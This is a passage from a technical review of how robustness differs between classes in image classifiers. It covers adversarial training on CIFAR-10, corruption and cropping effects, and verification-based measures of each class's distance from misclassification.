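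The paper's own figures can also be read as showing a milder disparity. Adversarial training raised clean error in every class, and when two errors grow by the same factor, the higher one gains more points. Cat's error grew by a factor of 3.1 and automobile's by 3.4, so automobile's proportional increase was slightly larger. The effect was still somewhat unequal, since errors grew by factors of 2.7 to 3.6 in the four weak classes and 1.8 to 3.4 in the other six, but the difference is much smaller than the jump from 9.5 to 28.7 points suggests.

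The comparison for robust recall is harder to interpret. Under attack at 8/255, an ordinary network's recall is zero for every class, so there is no gap between classes. Adversarial training creates a gap only in the sense that it raises recall more for some classes than for others.

### A model with two unequal classes

Xu and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the wider gap might be only a by-product of lower average accuracy. To test it, they built a mathematical model with two equally common classes. Each input is a list of d numbers, which follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on +η in the first class and −η in the second. The standard deviation is K·σ in the first class and σ in the second, with K greater than 1, so the first class is "wide" and the second "narrow". The classifier is linear, which means that it compares a weighted sum of the numbers with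 a threshold. An attacker may change each number by up to ε, where ε is smaller than η.

The derivation has four steps:

1. All d numbers are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weights. Only the threshold remains to be chosen.
2. Without an attacker, the best threshold lies where the two bell curves cross. More of the wide class than of the narrow class falls on the wrong side of it.
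3. The attacker does most damage by shifting every number by ε towards the other class. Training against this attack is therefore the same as ordinary training on two classes centred at +(η − ε) and −(η − ε).
4. As the centres move closer together, the crossing point moves towards the wide class. The narrow class has the taller curve, so in the region where the curves overlap, a threshold that cuts into the narrow class costs more errors than one that cuts into the wide class.

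Adversarial training thus raises the clean error of the wide class and lowers that of the narrow class. For example, suppose each input is a single number (d = 1), with η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1. The curves cross at −0.34 before the attacker's shift and at 0.24 after it.

| | Ordinary training (threshold −0.34) | Adversarial training (threshold 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, narrow class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
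| Clean error, wide class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Clean error, average | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Error under attack, narrow class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Error under attack, wide class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Error under attack, average | 25.3% | 23.0% |

Average clean error hardly changes, but the clean gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 17.6 points, so lower average accuracy does not fully explain the wider gap in this model. Under attack, ordinary training leaves the two classes almost equally vulnerable. Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack by 2.3 points but raises the wide class's error by 10. This happens because the procedure minimises average error, and it does so by misclassifying more inputs from the wide class, where each shift of the threshold adds the least error.

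The proof covers a linear classifier and two round, normally distributed classes whose distributions the trainer knows exactly. It also assumes that hard classes are hard because they are more spread out. If K is 1, the threshold stays at zero with or without an attacker, and no gap appears. Real networks are not linear, CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a network is trained on only a finite sample of each.

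On CIFAR-10, clean error rose in all ten classes, whereas this simple version predicts that it falls in the easy ones. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second group of input numbers, whose class averages lie so close together that an attacker can reverse them. An ordinary classifier uses these numbers, but a robust one has to ignore them. With this addition, clean error rises in both classes, and more in the wide one, which matches the measurements better. Xu and colleagues still built spread into the extended model as the source of difficulty, so the model is not evidence that spread makes cats hard to classify.

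### Spread within a class, or distance to its neighbours

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) argues that the distance between classes matters more than unequal spread. It keeps the two-class model with unequal spread but lets the distance between the centres vary, and proves that both the wide class's error and the gap between the two classes' errors shrink as the distance grows. In the numerical case above, moving the centres from ±2 to ±4 cuts the gap under attack from 24.4 points to 1.6, even though the wide class is still twice as wide as the other.

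With more than two classes, distance can produce a gap even when all classes have the same spread. For example, three classes might have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −3, 0 and 3, with thresholds halfway between them. The middle class can lose inputs on both sides, so its clean error is 13.4%, against 6.7% for each outer class. An attacker with an ε of 0.5 raises these errors to 31.7% and 15.9% without any change in the thresholds. The gap in points more than doubles, while the ratio stays at two to one. This invented case resembles the CIFAR-10 table in that the gap in points can grow a great deal without the training favouring any class.

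In their most convincing experiment, which uses real pictures, Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first classifier and the highest in the second. Because the cat pictures were the same, their variety cannot account for the difference. In a second experiment, they paired bird with deer, horse and truck, in order of increasing distance from bird. As the distance increased, bird's accuracy rose and the gap in accuracy between the two classes shrank.

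They also compared all ten CIFAR-10 classes in networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any change in the classifier's output under attack. Classes that lay further from the others on average had higher robust accuracy, while spread within a class showed no apparent relation to it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because it has only ten data points and the distances come from the trained networks themselves. A network that confuses cats with dogs will probably also place them close together, so a short distance may result from the confusion rather than cause it.

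Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that ImageNet classes with low clean accuracy had more varied features, meaning that the numbers a network computes internally differed more between pictures of the same class. They derived an upper bound on each class's error that grows with this spread. A higher bound does not prove a higher error, but when they trained a CIFAR-100 network with a penalty on spread, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the hard third of classes and 0.9 on the easy third.

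The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because one concerns 10 classes under attack and the other 1,000 classes without an attack. A correlation that is visible among 1,000 classes can easily be lost among 10. Both findings rely on measurements inside trained networks. Together with the two-class model, they suggest that the differences between classes depend on how much the classes overlap, which increases with spread and decreases with distance. The evidence for distance is stronger for cats in CIFAR-10, because researchers tested only that explanation by changing the neighbouring classes and observing the result.

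### Shared features and backgrounds

Two classes lie close together in a network when the network detects the same features in both, such as fur, four legs or a kind of background. This fits Schwinn and colleagues' finding that errors under attack are concentrated in similar pairs, such as cat and dog. In *Analysis and Applications*, attacks on STL-10 almost never made a network classify a dog as a truck. Benz and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 without any attack. The dataset's classes form 20 groups of five, and networks often confused classes in the "people" group with one another but almost never with reptiles.

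Removing a neighbouring class from the training set tests whether it causes a class's weakness. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack caused 200 cat pictures to be classified as dogs. *Analysis and Applications* removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network, after which 119 of the 200 pictures withstood the attack. The dog class therefore accounted for a good part of these failures. The other 81 pictures were still misclassified, as a picture near the border with one class is often near the border with another.

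The feature that classes share can be in the background rather than the object. The same researchers coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits so that some digits shared a background and others did not. Under attack, the classifier confused the digits that shared a background, whatever their shapes. Without an attack, the backgrounds had far less influence. On CIFAR-10, they noticed that the most robust cat pictures had plain white backgrounds, and they replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test pictures with white. Cat's robust recall rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Some of cat's weakness under attack therefore comes from the backgrounds of its pictures.

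Another possible explanation is that hard classes depend on non-robust features, which are image patterns that help a classifier but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. If so, a network trained without these features should treat the classes more evenly. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of two versions of the training set, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust ones. The accuracy gaps between classes appeared in both cases, which counts against non-robust features as the main cause, at least for clean accuracy.

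### Is the weakness in the data or in the network?

Benz and colleagues conclude that the gaps between classes come from the dataset, because the gaps are similar across networks. Shah and colleagues found cat weakest in 13 of their 17 classifiers and dog weakest in the other four, and they lean toward the same explanation. This recurrence rules out the possibility that each network has its own accidental weak spots, but it cannot show whether the cause is the data or something else the networks share. Nearly all of them were trained on the same 50,000 pictures, using some form of adversarial training that minimises average error, and most are convolutional networks of closely related design.

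The 17 classifiers that Shah and colleagues scored are not independent, because 11 of them come from only four lead authors. If each lead author is counted once, cat is the weakest class for six out of ten, dog is the weakest for three, and one has a classifier of each kind. Cat still has a majority, but a smaller one than the 13 out of 17 it has when every classifier is counted.

Results that differ between networks on the same data are more informative. On MNIST, agreement between two network designs on which digits were hard was only 0.64, and Bosman and colleagues found that networks can differ considerably in robustness on the same digit. Some of this may be noise, since a good MNIST classifier makes so few errors per digit that a handful of pictures can change the ranking. Noise is a less likely explanation for a difference Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They used the same data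 and kind of adversarial training for two networks. On unaltered pictures, the error rate for cats was 34.8% in the smaller network and 24.6% in the larger one, where dog became the worst class.

Changing the training while holding the data fixed can also change a class's robustness, so the data alone does not determine which classes are weak. In TRADES, a parameter sets how strongly training penalises changes in the output under attack. *Analysis and Applications* reports that lowering it from 6 to 0.5 for dog alone raised cat's robust recall from 26.2% to 33.6% and reduced dog's from 43.0% to 34.1%, although the cat pictures and their treatment in training were unchanged. Lee and colleagues' training method, which adjusts the treatment of each class according to its neighbours, raised the lowest robust recall on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered average robust accuracy by less than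 one point.

The evidence fits the view that the data largely determine which classes overlap, and so which are at risk, while training determines how the errors fall among them. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs overlap so strongly that the same classes come out weakest under most training recipes. On MNIST, where the digits are easy to tell apart, the network has more influence on the ranking. A published ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which classes to examine first in an application, but it does not replace testing the classifier in use. The scores also depend on the list of classes. If the maker of a sign classifier adds a sign that resembles "stop", the old score for "stop" no longer applies, because its robust recall may fall even though its own pictures have not changed.

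## How classes differ under blur, weather, rotation and other transformations

Fog, blur and camera tilt reduce accuracy much more on some classes than on others, even though they don't target any particular class. The classes they affect most are not always the ones most vulnerable to adversarial attack, partly because a transformation can destroy the detail that identifies a class.

### Corruption levels and ranges of angles

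The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made in 2019 by adding simulated noise, blur, weather and digital processing effects, which they call corruptions, to the ordinary test images. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, each at five severities, so a full test needs 95 altered versions of every image.

Severity levels are not comparable between corruptions. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy on one question set by 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did even at high severity. At severity 5, the top of the scale, a corruption may hide the object completely, so a failure is weak evidence about the classifier. *SwordBench* leaves out that level for this reason.

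Geometric changes are defined by a range rather than a severity level. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) tests traffic-sign classifiers on GTSRB with rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing, each within fixed bounds. A tester can search these ranges far more thoroughly than the pixel changes available to an attacker. For example, rotating a picture from −30° to 30° in steps of 1° gives 61 versions. Combining these with whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, horizontally and vertically, gives 61 × 49 = 2,989 versions, which is few enough to test them all.

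The tester can then either require a correct answer on every version of a picture or average the results across versions. A picture that the classifier gets wrong at one angle out of 61 scores 0% under the strict rule and 98.4% under the average. The strict rule suits a sign that may hang crooked at any one angle for months, while the average suits a camera whose tilt keeps changing.

The permitted changes can also depend on the class. The 2021 study mirrored a sign only if the mirror image still belonged to the same class, because a mirrored "keep right" sign means "keep left". Similarly, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, while a 0 is still a 0.

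### A corruption score for one class

*AgroVisNet* (2026), which tests a classifier of crop diseases, measures the harm from a corruption as the mean drop in accuracy. The same formula works for a single class c:

drop(c) = clean recall of c − mean recall of c over severities 1 to 5

Averaging over severity levels can hide a sudden failure. JPEG compression reduced the crop classifier's accuracy by only 7.7 points on average, but accuracy stayed above 95% up to severity 4 and then fell to 67.8% at severity 5.

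The drop also depends on how well the classifier recognised the class on clean images. Suppose fog lowers recall from 95% to 76% for "lorry" and from 60% to 45% for "bicycle". Lorry loses more points (19 against 15), but bicycle loses a larger share of its correct answers (25% against 20%) and is still much weaker. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about videos. Glass occlusion, the most harmful corruption in the test, lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on the most basic questions and 14.0 on the most demanding ones, where clean accuracy was lower and may have had less room to fall.

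Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, therefore divide the change by clean accuracy. Applied to one class, their formula becomes:

relative change(c) = (recall under corruption − clean recall) ÷ clean recall

The relative change in recall is −20% for lorry and −25% for bicycle. It needs to be reported with the clean recall, because a class whose recall falls from 4% to 3% also has a relative change of −25%.

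### CIFAR-10 classes under corruption

Medi and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on 17 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, including four kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost and fog. They found that bird, deer and dog, the weakest classes on unaltered pictures, were also the weakest across the corruption types. Cat again had the highest Class False Positive Score. The size of these weaknesses varied with the corruption.

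The results are charts of class-wise accuracy, mostly on scales from about 20% to 90%. The charts probably show ordinary recall, because the formula printed in the paper also counts true negatives and could hardly give several classes values near the bottom of that scale. Even so, they don't show that corruption is especially harmful to birds, because a class that starts with the lowest accuracy will stay lowest if a corruption lowers every class's accuracy by about the same amount.

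Benz and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-56 without adversarial training. Its average accuracy was 93.7% on clean pictures, 91.9% with changed brightness, 75.0% with changed contrast and 41.6% with Gaussian noise. Dog was the weakest class under most corruptions, and by a wide margin under frost and pixelation.

Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was much higher for frog than for any other class, but the network also mislabelled many noisy pictures of other classes as frogs.

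Larger and newer models are still sensitive to corruption. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur lowered average accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4% in a test without task-specific training.

### When a transformation removes what identifies a class

Blur removes fine detail and leaves large shapes mostly intact. It should therefore do more harm to a class that a network recognises by fur or scales than to one it recognises by outline. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that reliance on texture makes vision models particularly sensitive to blur.

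The clearest class-by-class measurements are for cropping. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on progressively smaller crops of pictures. Average accuracy suggested that a crop keeps enough information until less than about 30% of the picture remains. For some classes 8% was enough, while accuracy on others began to fall at around 50%. The same classes were sensitive in all six networks, so combining the networks' predictions would not remove the difference.

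One detail of a traffic sign's design may greatly affect how accurately a classifier recognises it. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) trained classifiers on artificial pictures of 24 signs, adding noise, blur or rain and reducing the resolution to imitate distance. Classifiers trained on the German designs were 82.0% accurate overall on the current Austrian versions of the same signs, but only 1.13% accurate on the sign for trucks with trailers.

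The German sign shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maps of the pixels that influenced the classifiers' answers suggest that the front of the truck mattered, though Maletzky and colleagues caution that further experiments are needed to confirm this. A new design is a different kind of change from fog or blur, but snow on that part of the sign would hide the same detail.

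### Training on transformed pictures

Developers often add randomly cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of pictures to the training set. This practice, called data augmentation, usually raises average accuracy, but Balestriero and colleagues found that it can lower accuracy for individual classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops and varied the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the picture down to 8%. As the crops got smaller, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% for "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% for "academic gown".

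They attribute this mainly to lost information. If crops often cut off what identifies a class, the network gets fewer useful examples of it, even when every class has the same number of pictures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay, which doesn't alter any pictures, also helped some classes and harmed others.

The harm can carry over to new tasks. Cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one category from 70% to 30% when the networks were reused to classify 10,000 categories of plants and animals.

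Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, that these losses on ImageNet were partly due to its labels. When they used labels that list every plausible answer for a picture, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. The average loss in the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and "barn spider" now had its highest accuracy under the strongest cropping.

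The effect also depends on the network. The 2022 study's tests ruled out a benefit from cropping, at 95% confidence, for 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50, but for only 1.0% in a vision transformer and 0.1% in ConvNeXt, both newer designs.

Kirichenko and colleagues trace much of the remaining harm to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to predict "car" when shown a wheel, and recall for "wheel" falls. This would explain why Balestriero and colleagues' remedy failed. They stopped cropping the harmed classes, such as "wheel", but the harm came from crops of "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that had gained the most false positives.

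| Cropping during training | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 53.9% | 76.8% |
| Mild for every class | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| None for the harmed classes | 43.0% | 76.1% |
| Milder for 50 classes with more false positives | 56.3% | 76.7% |

The last method recovered nearly half of what mild cropping gained for the harmed classes, while barely lowering the average. About 53% of the confusions in the most affected classes were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, and 16% were between near-synonyms such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The other 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. These may be the most serious, since they are real mistakes that better labels wouldn't remove.

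*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) also finds class-dependent effects in augmentation methods that combine two training pictures into one. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeats the cropping experiments on three smaller datasets and finds that the effect varies with the data and the network design. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the gap between the best and worst classes and presents a training method that reduced this widening on five datasets.

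### Do class rankings carry over between datasets and models?

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested six models on four collections of aerial and satellite images. For each class, it reports the relative loss in F-score, which combines precision and recall. The study used adversarial attacks, with PGD at an l∞ limit of 2/255, so its results don't measure robustness to weather or blur, but they do show how far a ranking of classes can carry over even when the type of perturbation stays the same.

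Roads lost 9% to 12% of their F-score in the HiUCD-Mini collection and 98% to 100% in JL1. The ranking of classes also changed between models on the same images. In JL1, cropland lost 96% with the HRSCD4 model and 17% with FoBa. Buildings were the least affected class for HRSCD4, while cropland was the least affected for FoBa. The study concludes that no ranking of classes holds universally. Some of the variation between collections may come from image resolution, since one pixel covers 10 cm of ground in HiUCD-Mini and 75 cm in JL1.

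The study warns against reading a small loss on a rare class as robustness. In HiUCD-Mini, for example, bridges were involved in only 0.45% of the changes. The model FoBa lost 0% of its F-score for bridges, but that score was only 0.05 out of 100 before the attack. Another model, EGMSNet, lost 7.4% from a starting score of 74, so it was far better at recognising bridges under attack.

Leaving out rare classes avoids such misleading figures, but it gives users no score for a rare class their application depends on. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, shows results only for classes with more than 100 examples in its main dataset.

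### Does rank under attack predict rank under transformations?

On CIFAR-10, a class's rank under attack roughly predicts whether it will be weak under corruption, but not the order of the weak classes. In Benz and colleagues' test, cat was the weakest class under attack, while dog was the weakest under most corruptions. That attack was mild, leaving the undefended network with 59.5% accuracy. For Medi and colleagues' networks, deer was the weakest class under attack and among the three weakest under corruptions.

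Two class rankings can have a high rank correlation and still disagree on the order of many classes. This statistic is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. If two rankings of ten classes agree on which four are weakest but are random within the weak four and the strong six, their rank correlation still averages about 0.73, even though neither ranking helps predict the other's order within either group.

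The ranking of classes may also change with the level of corruption. In the traffic-sign experiment, the order shifted widely between levels, but much of this may be chance, because the accuracies were close together and each level had its own classifier.

Attacks can also have a far larger effect than random changes. In the remote sensing study, weak Gaussian noise within the attack's limit of 2/255 lowered the models' average F-scores by at most 0.05%, while the PGD attack lowered them by 85% to 90%. Siedel and colleagues note that training against one type of perturbation gives only limited or selective improvement against the other.

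Clean recall may explain much of whatever agreement exists between class weaknesses under attack and under corruption, since the four classes that Xu and colleagues found weakest under attack also had the highest clean error in their ordinary network. If a class is weak on clean, attacked and corrupted pictures, the attack result may add little to what clean recall already predicts about fog or blur. A carmaker that needs to know how well its classifier reads stop signs in fog therefore has to test it under that condition.

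## Measuring how far each class is from being misclassified

Robust recall at a fixed ε counts an image that barely passes the same as one that could withstand a perturbation ten times larger. Testers can instead measure the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify each image, and compare these sizes between classes.

### Why a single perturbation size can mislead

In their 2024 study of MNIST classifiers, Bosman and colleagues give the robust accuracy of two networks at two perturbation sizes under the l∞ distance:

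| Network | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| mnist_relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% |

A tester who used only the smaller ε would slightly prefer the first network, but the second network leads by 31.5 points at the larger ε.

The percentages seem to leave out images that the networks misclassified without any perturbation. The second network correctly classified 935 of its 1,000 unaltered test images, so its robust accuracy over all of them could not reach 93.9%. If the figures describe the test images, counting the misclassified ones as failures gives the first network 92.4% and the second 87.8% at the smaller ε, and 39.4% and 67.2% at the larger. The first network still does better at the smaller ε and worse at the larger.

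These results cover all ten digits together, but two classes within one network can trade places in the same way. The critical ε of an image is the largest perturbation size at which a proof still guarantees the correct answer. Suppose a tester finds these values for four images of each of two signs:

| Class | Critical ε of the four images | Mean | Robust recall at 0.02 | Robust recall at 0.07 |
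|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.045 | 100% | 0% |
| Give way | 0.01, 0.02, 0.09, 0.12 | 0.060 | 75% | 50% |

A class's robust recall at a given ε is the share of its images whose critical ε is at least that large. "Stop" is more robust than "give way" against small perturbations but less robust against large ones, so neither class is more robust at every ε. A class's robustness distribution is the full set of its images' critical ε values, from which its robust recall at any ε can be calculated.

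### From one image to a comparison of classes

The search for an image's critical ε has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a grid of perturbation sizes. The 2024 study used 0.001 to 0.8 in steps of 0.002.
2. A program called a verifier takes one of these sizes and looks for either a proof that no perturbation up to that size changes the answer, or an adversarial example. It may also run out of time or memory.
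3. After a proof, the tester tries a larger size, and after an adversarial example, a smaller one. An image that is safe at one size is also safe at every smaller size, so each result rules out part of the grid. If every query succeeds, about nine are enough for 400 sizes.
4. The search ends when two neighbouring sizes give different results. With a proof at 0.003 and an adversarial example at 0.005, the tester records 0.003.

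If the queries fail at perturbation sizes between the largest one proved safe and the smallest one with a known adversarial example, the tester records the largest size proved safe. This is a lower bound on the image's robustness.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. The networks in these studies consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units output zero, the calculation is linear and easy to check. There are far too many combinations of zero and nonzero units to check one by one, so the verifier splits them into groups and discards a group as soon as it can prove that the network chooses the correct class for every combination in it.

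Running two queries at once saves waiting time. The tester can cancel the query for the smaller size if the larger size proves safe, or the query for the larger size if the smaller one produces an adversarial example. In the fuller 2025 journal paper, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, this cut the average wait per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9 but raised total processor time from 2.8 hours to 3.5.

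To compare two classes, the tester plots for each the share of images whose critical ε is at or below each perturbation size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two curves to check whether chance could easily produce a gap that large. In the invented example, the gap is 50 percentage points, because half of the "give way" images have a critical ε of 0.02 or less and none of the "stop" images do. With four images per class, chance could easily produce that gap. With 100 per class, a gap of about 20 points is significant at the usual 5% level. A significant result shows that the distributions differ, but not which class is more robust, because the curves may cross.

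### Ten digits in three networks

Bosman and colleagues applied this method to three MNIST networks that had no adversarial training. They chose these networks from a pool of 12 because each had the highest median or the highest minimum critical ε. For each digit, they drew 100 test images and 100 training images at random, then excluded from each network's distribution the images it misclassified. For the digit 8, this left only 83 test images for mnist_relu_4_1024. Each query had one processor core, 20 GB of memory and a limit of one hour. Time or memory ran out in about 2% of cases.

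The paper's main text reports significant differences between digits, but its appendix shows exceptions. About four fifths of the 135 pairs of digits, 45 in each of three networks, differed at the 5% level. In mnist-net, 2 and 4 did not differ significantly. The study did not correct for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results among 135.

The distributions for the same digit differed between networks in 58 of 60 comparisons, which covered ten digits, three pairs of networks, and both training and test images. One network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. Within a single digit, such as six, the images that were easy to perturb in one network were not always easy to perturb in another.

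In a second experiment, Bosman and colleagues used one-to-one verification to measure how far images of the digit 9 were from being misclassified as each of the other nine digits. They chose 9 because earlier work had found that its error rate varied most with the target class. They again used 100 test and 100 training images. About 85% of the pairs of target classes had significantly different distributions. For target 6, the critical values in mnist-net spread over a much wider range than in mnist_relu_4_1024 and seemed to form three clusters. Bosman and colleagues do not explain the clusters.

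The study reports its class results as box plots and significance tests, which give stronger evidence that the classes differ than evidence of how much. It also covers only small, undefended networks on the easiest of the common image datasets.

### Traffic signs and the limits of verification

The 2025 journal paper extends the method to CIFAR-10 and GTSRB traffic signs, but it gives results for whole networks rather than for classes. Bosman and colleagues used 100 test images from each dataset and allowed an hour per query. GTSRB has 43 classes, so they had about two images per class, too few to estimate a distribution for any one class even if every query had succeeded.

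Many queries failed. The table counts an image as partly resolved if at least one query failed between its largest proved size and the smallest size with an adversarial example. The average gap is the mean distance between those two sizes. If no queries had failed, it would be one grid step, which is 0.002 for MNIST and 0.0039 for the other datasets.

| Network | Training | Partly resolved images | Images with no result | Average gap |
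|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Adversarial | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
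| GTSRB, convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

The gap in the last row is about 12/255, larger than the 8/255 perturbation this network was trained to resist. A critical ε this uncertain cannot be used to rank classes. Bosman and colleagues conclude that their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB distributions are too imprecise for general statements.

The results also give a rough idea of how large a network can be verified. Judging by the layer sizes, the MNIST network in the table has about three million weights, and the verifier narrowed most of its critical values to a small range. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network has roughly 8 to 10 million weights, and the verifier produced no result for between 30% and 62% of its images. Newer hardware would help, since the experiments ran on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, but according to the journal paper, verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art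 networks, which can have billions of weights.

Adversarial training also made most networks harder to verify, so the method works least well on the defended classifiers that safety assessors would want to use it on. One exception was a small MNIST network trained with DiffAI, which uses bounds like the verifier's during training. Its average gap was 0.006, compared with 0.012 after ordinary training.

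### How many images a class needs

Computing a critical ε can take hours, so the number of images per class matters. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a distribution by one of its low quantiles. For a permitted error of 5%, the robustness margin is the perturbation size that 95% of correctly classified images withstand. They define it for whole networks, but the same calculation works for a single class if the tester also reports clean recall. Recall is needed because the margin excludes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

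One way to calculate a confidence interval is to sort the critical values and use two of them as the endpoints. With 100 images and a 5% error, the 95% interval runs from the second-lowest value to the eleventh-lowest. This works whatever the shape of the distribution. Another way is to assume the values are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and use all of them to estimate the low end.

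On three MNIST networks, the first method needed at least 200 images to identify reliably which of two networks had the higher margin, and the second needed about 100. This reduction depends on the log-normal assumption. In the journal paper, a log-normal distribution fitted 11 of 12 ordinary MNIST networks but mostly failed to fit adversarially trained ones. Testers should therefore plan to use at least 200 images for an adversarially trained classifier.

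Like robust recall, a margin is a single point on the curve. Kielhöfer and colleagues found that mnist-net and mnist_relu_4_1024 had equal margins at 5%, although the two networks differ by 31.5 points at an ε of 0.04. Their curves meet near the 5% point, so a tester who looked only at the margin would call them equally robust.

### Random noise instead of the worst case

Critical ε depends on the single most damaging perturbation, however rare such perturbations are around the image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure how common they are. The average-case robustness of an input x is the probability that random noise leaves the classifier's answer unchanged:

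p(x) = P[answer to (x + noise) = answer to x]

Suppose 99% of the noisy versions of one image keep their label, but only 1% of another's do. Both images fail a worst-case test, but random noise is far more likely to cause the second to be misclassified.

The two measures can differ greatly for images. Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image at an l2 distance m from the decision boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value, the probability that the classification stays the same is p = Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, m = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of about 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary. But almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary, so it changes the classification only about once in 3.5 million tries. An attacker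 can change it with a perturbation barely longer than 0.5.

The simplest way to estimate p is to classify many noisy copies of an image, but Han and colleagues found that this takes about 10,000 copies per image. Their faster estimators replace the network near each image with a linear approximation and use it to calculate p. With more than two classes, the calculation must also avoid double-counting noise that crosses the boundaries with two wrong classes. On a graphics processor, the more accurate estimator cut the run time for 50 CIFAR-10 images from about 20 minutes to 6 seconds. The approximation worsens as the noise grows, because a network is roughly linear only over short distances.

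In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average-case robustness was much higher for frog than for airplane. In a network that classifies photographs of clothing, it was much higher for sandal than for pullover. The CIFAR-10 order was reversed in Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where robust recall under attack was higher for airplane than for frog. The two networks were also trained differently, so the type of perturbation may not be the whole explanation.

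A class can also have high average-case robustness because the network favors that class when pictures are noisy. Benz and colleagues found that Gaussian noise made their network label pictures of many other classes as frogs. A network that answers "frog" whenever a picture is noisy gives every frog picture a perfect score, but its "frog" answers become unreliable. The score also compares each answer with the network's original answer rather than the true class, so a picture that the network always gets wrong can score 100%. To get a class-level score for correct answers, a tester has to set the scores of misclassified pictures to zero.

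### Distance to the nearest counterfactual

*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) describes a tool that needs only a model's outputs, whereas verification needs the network's weights. The tool works on tabular data, such as loan applications, and looks for each input's nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar input that gets a different output. If the model rejects an applicant with an income of $35,000 but would accept the same person with $40,000, the second application is a counterfactual of the first.

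The class-level score is the average distance from a class's inputs to their nearest counterfactuals:

score(c) = mean of d(x, nearest counterfactual of x) over the inputs x of class c

For a numerical feature, d is the difference between the two values divided by a typical range or spread. For a categorical feature, such as job type, d is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. De and colleagues recommend the class-level score when errors on one class carry more risk than errors on others, but they report only overall scores for their experiments.

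The search starts from the closest correctly classified training example with a different answer, then swaps feature values between it and the input to find something closer. Any counterfactual it finds does change the answer, but a closer one may exist. The measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, whereas a verified critical ε is a lower bound. The search also favours plausible counterfactuals with few changed features, so it can skip closer ones.

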